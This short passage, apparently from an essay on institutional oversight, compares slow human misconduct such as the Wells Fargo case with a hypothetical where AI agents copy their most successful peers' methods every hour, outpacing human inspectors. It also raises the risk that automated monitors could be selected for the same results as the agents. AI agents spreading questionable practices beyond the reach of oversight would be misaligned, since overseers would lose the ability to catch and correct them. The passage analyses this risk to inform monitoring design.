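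Outside enforcement seems to have protected the more durable procedures, but it weakens when practices change quickly. Wells Fargo's misconduct went on for about 14 years before the 2016 settlements, and outsiders still had time to uncover it and force changes. If AI agents copied the methods of their most successful peers every hour, human inspectors would need automated systems to keep up, and would have to make sure that nobody was selecting those systems for the same results as the agents.
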